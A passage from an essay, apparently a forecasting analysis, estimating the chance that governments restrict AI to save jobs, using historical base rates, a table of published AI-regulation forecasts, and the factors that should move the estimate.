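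The estimate also depends on which countries are included. In July 1933 the German government restricted machinery in cigar factories to keep hand rollers employed. In 1985 India passed a law that reserved certain kinds of cloth for handlooms, so power looms could not legally make them. Both were national rules, binding on private firms and meant to protect jobs, and the British and American record has no such rule. Adding them as two more cases raises the estimate from 12.5% to 30%.

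That isn't a fair correction, though, because I chose Germany and India for their laws. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a chapter of teaching notes on forecasting, describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. The article grouped him with candidates who were good with the media but could never be president, so its definition of the group assumed he would lose. A sound estimate would need a list of countries that had a public alarm, drawn up before anyone checked which of them had passed a law.

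### Published forecasts

I know of no published forecast of whether a government will restrict AI to save jobs. Forecasters have mostly asked about safety law. The fullest survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), questioned AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records in forecasting contests. Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026) reports the price on Polymarket, a betting market, and Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows a similar contract and its rules. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) pools predictions from 43 people, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* pools predictions about federal legislation. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, 16 traders had bet on whether AI job losses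 will be a leading public issue by 2030.

| Event | Source | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |
| Federal AI safety law by the end of 2026 | Miller | 30 May 2026 | 13% |
| Federal law restricting products that use language models by 1 January 2027 | Solflare | March 2026 | 32% |
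| Licences to train large models, US or California, before 2026 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 10% |
| Federal law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | 1% |
| AI job loss among the most discussed issues by 2030 | Manifold | September 2025 | 72% |

The licences were never introduced, so the 10% forecast was on the right side of 50%. RAND's 1% forecast is not very informative, because the question had only 26 days left to run. Congress had enacted none of the three main bills on frontier AI by early December 2026, so the two contracts that expire at the end of the year will probably pay out to the sceptics.

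The experts' forecast of 50% by 2030 fits the history of alarms about danger better than the history of alarms about jobs. Of the five dangerous technologies discussed earlier, all but British factory boilers led to binding rules somewhere within a few decades. From four cases in five, Laplace's rule gives a 71% chance for the next such technology. That figure is not for a deadline as short as 2030, and it is subject to the same biases.

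Deciding which events count has already been a problem for this forecast. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models be closed to foreign nationals. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the order because Anthropic had already released the models.

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, asked about 20 experts and forecasters what governments would do about AI. The group gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. That October President Biden ordered companies to do so, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order. Like the cotton mills' limits, the rule lasted less than two years, so whether 15% was too low depends on whether a short-lived rule counts.

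In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes the boldest prediction, that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. McGuire also warns that delay will produce a hasty law after a crisis. Polls of what voters care about most could settle the election prediction by 2028. Together with Manifold's 72%, that prediction suggests that forecasters find loud public alarm easier to imagine than new law.

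### What should change the estimate

Past waves suggest that unemployment does little to predict restrictions. If the 1930s count as a wave that led to restrictions, that wave came in a slump, but so did three of the five that didn't: the Luddites, the Swing riots and the British microchip scare. Smoothing these counts with Laplace's rule makes a slump 67% likely in waves that lead to restrictions and 57% likely in waves that don't. A slump should therefore raise a 25% estimate of the chance of restrictions only to 28%.

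The estimate for retraining should move much more. Congress did little after its automation hearings in 1955, a prosperous year, but passed the training law soon after the recession of 1960–61. If unemployment went above 7% again, as it did in 1961, I would put the chance of a federal retraining law above one half. If it fell steadily, as it did afterwards, I would cut the estimate for every measure. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports a forecast that unemployment among young graduates will double from 6% to 12% by 2035 while total employment falls by about 3%. A rise confined to graduates might barely raise the national rate.

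The availability of other work nearby affects the chance of unrest more than the chance of new laws. Threshing machines were associated with a much smaller increase in riots near manufacturing towns than elsewhere. If clerks who lose office jobs can't find other work within reach, protests become more likely. But the Swing riots were followed by harsher poor relief and no ban on threshers, so the estimated chance of restrictions should rise only a little.

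The political influence of the affected profession should raise the estimate more, especially for narrow rules. Guild masters kept machines out because rulers listened to them, and lawyers and doctors have similar influence over who may practise. A rule that only a licensed lawyer may file a court document is far more likely than a general limit on AI in offices. Who governs also matters. Chueri and Törnberg found that restriction is the main response only on the radical left, while the radical right sides with the parties that want faster adoption. Their category of restriction also includes milder measures, such as giving workers a say in how employers use AI. A radical-left party entering government would be a reason to raise the estimate, unlike another angry speech from the opposition.

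A visible accident should change the forecast for safety rules more than any other. Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 10% chance of American limits on computing power for AI by 2025, but 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the United States adopted no such limits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. A quarter of that risk falls before 2031, which makes the chance by then roughly 15%. Such an accident should barely change the forecast for job protection. If AI crashed a power grid, Congress might require tests before companies release new models, but a firm that had replaced its clerks could keep using a model that passed.
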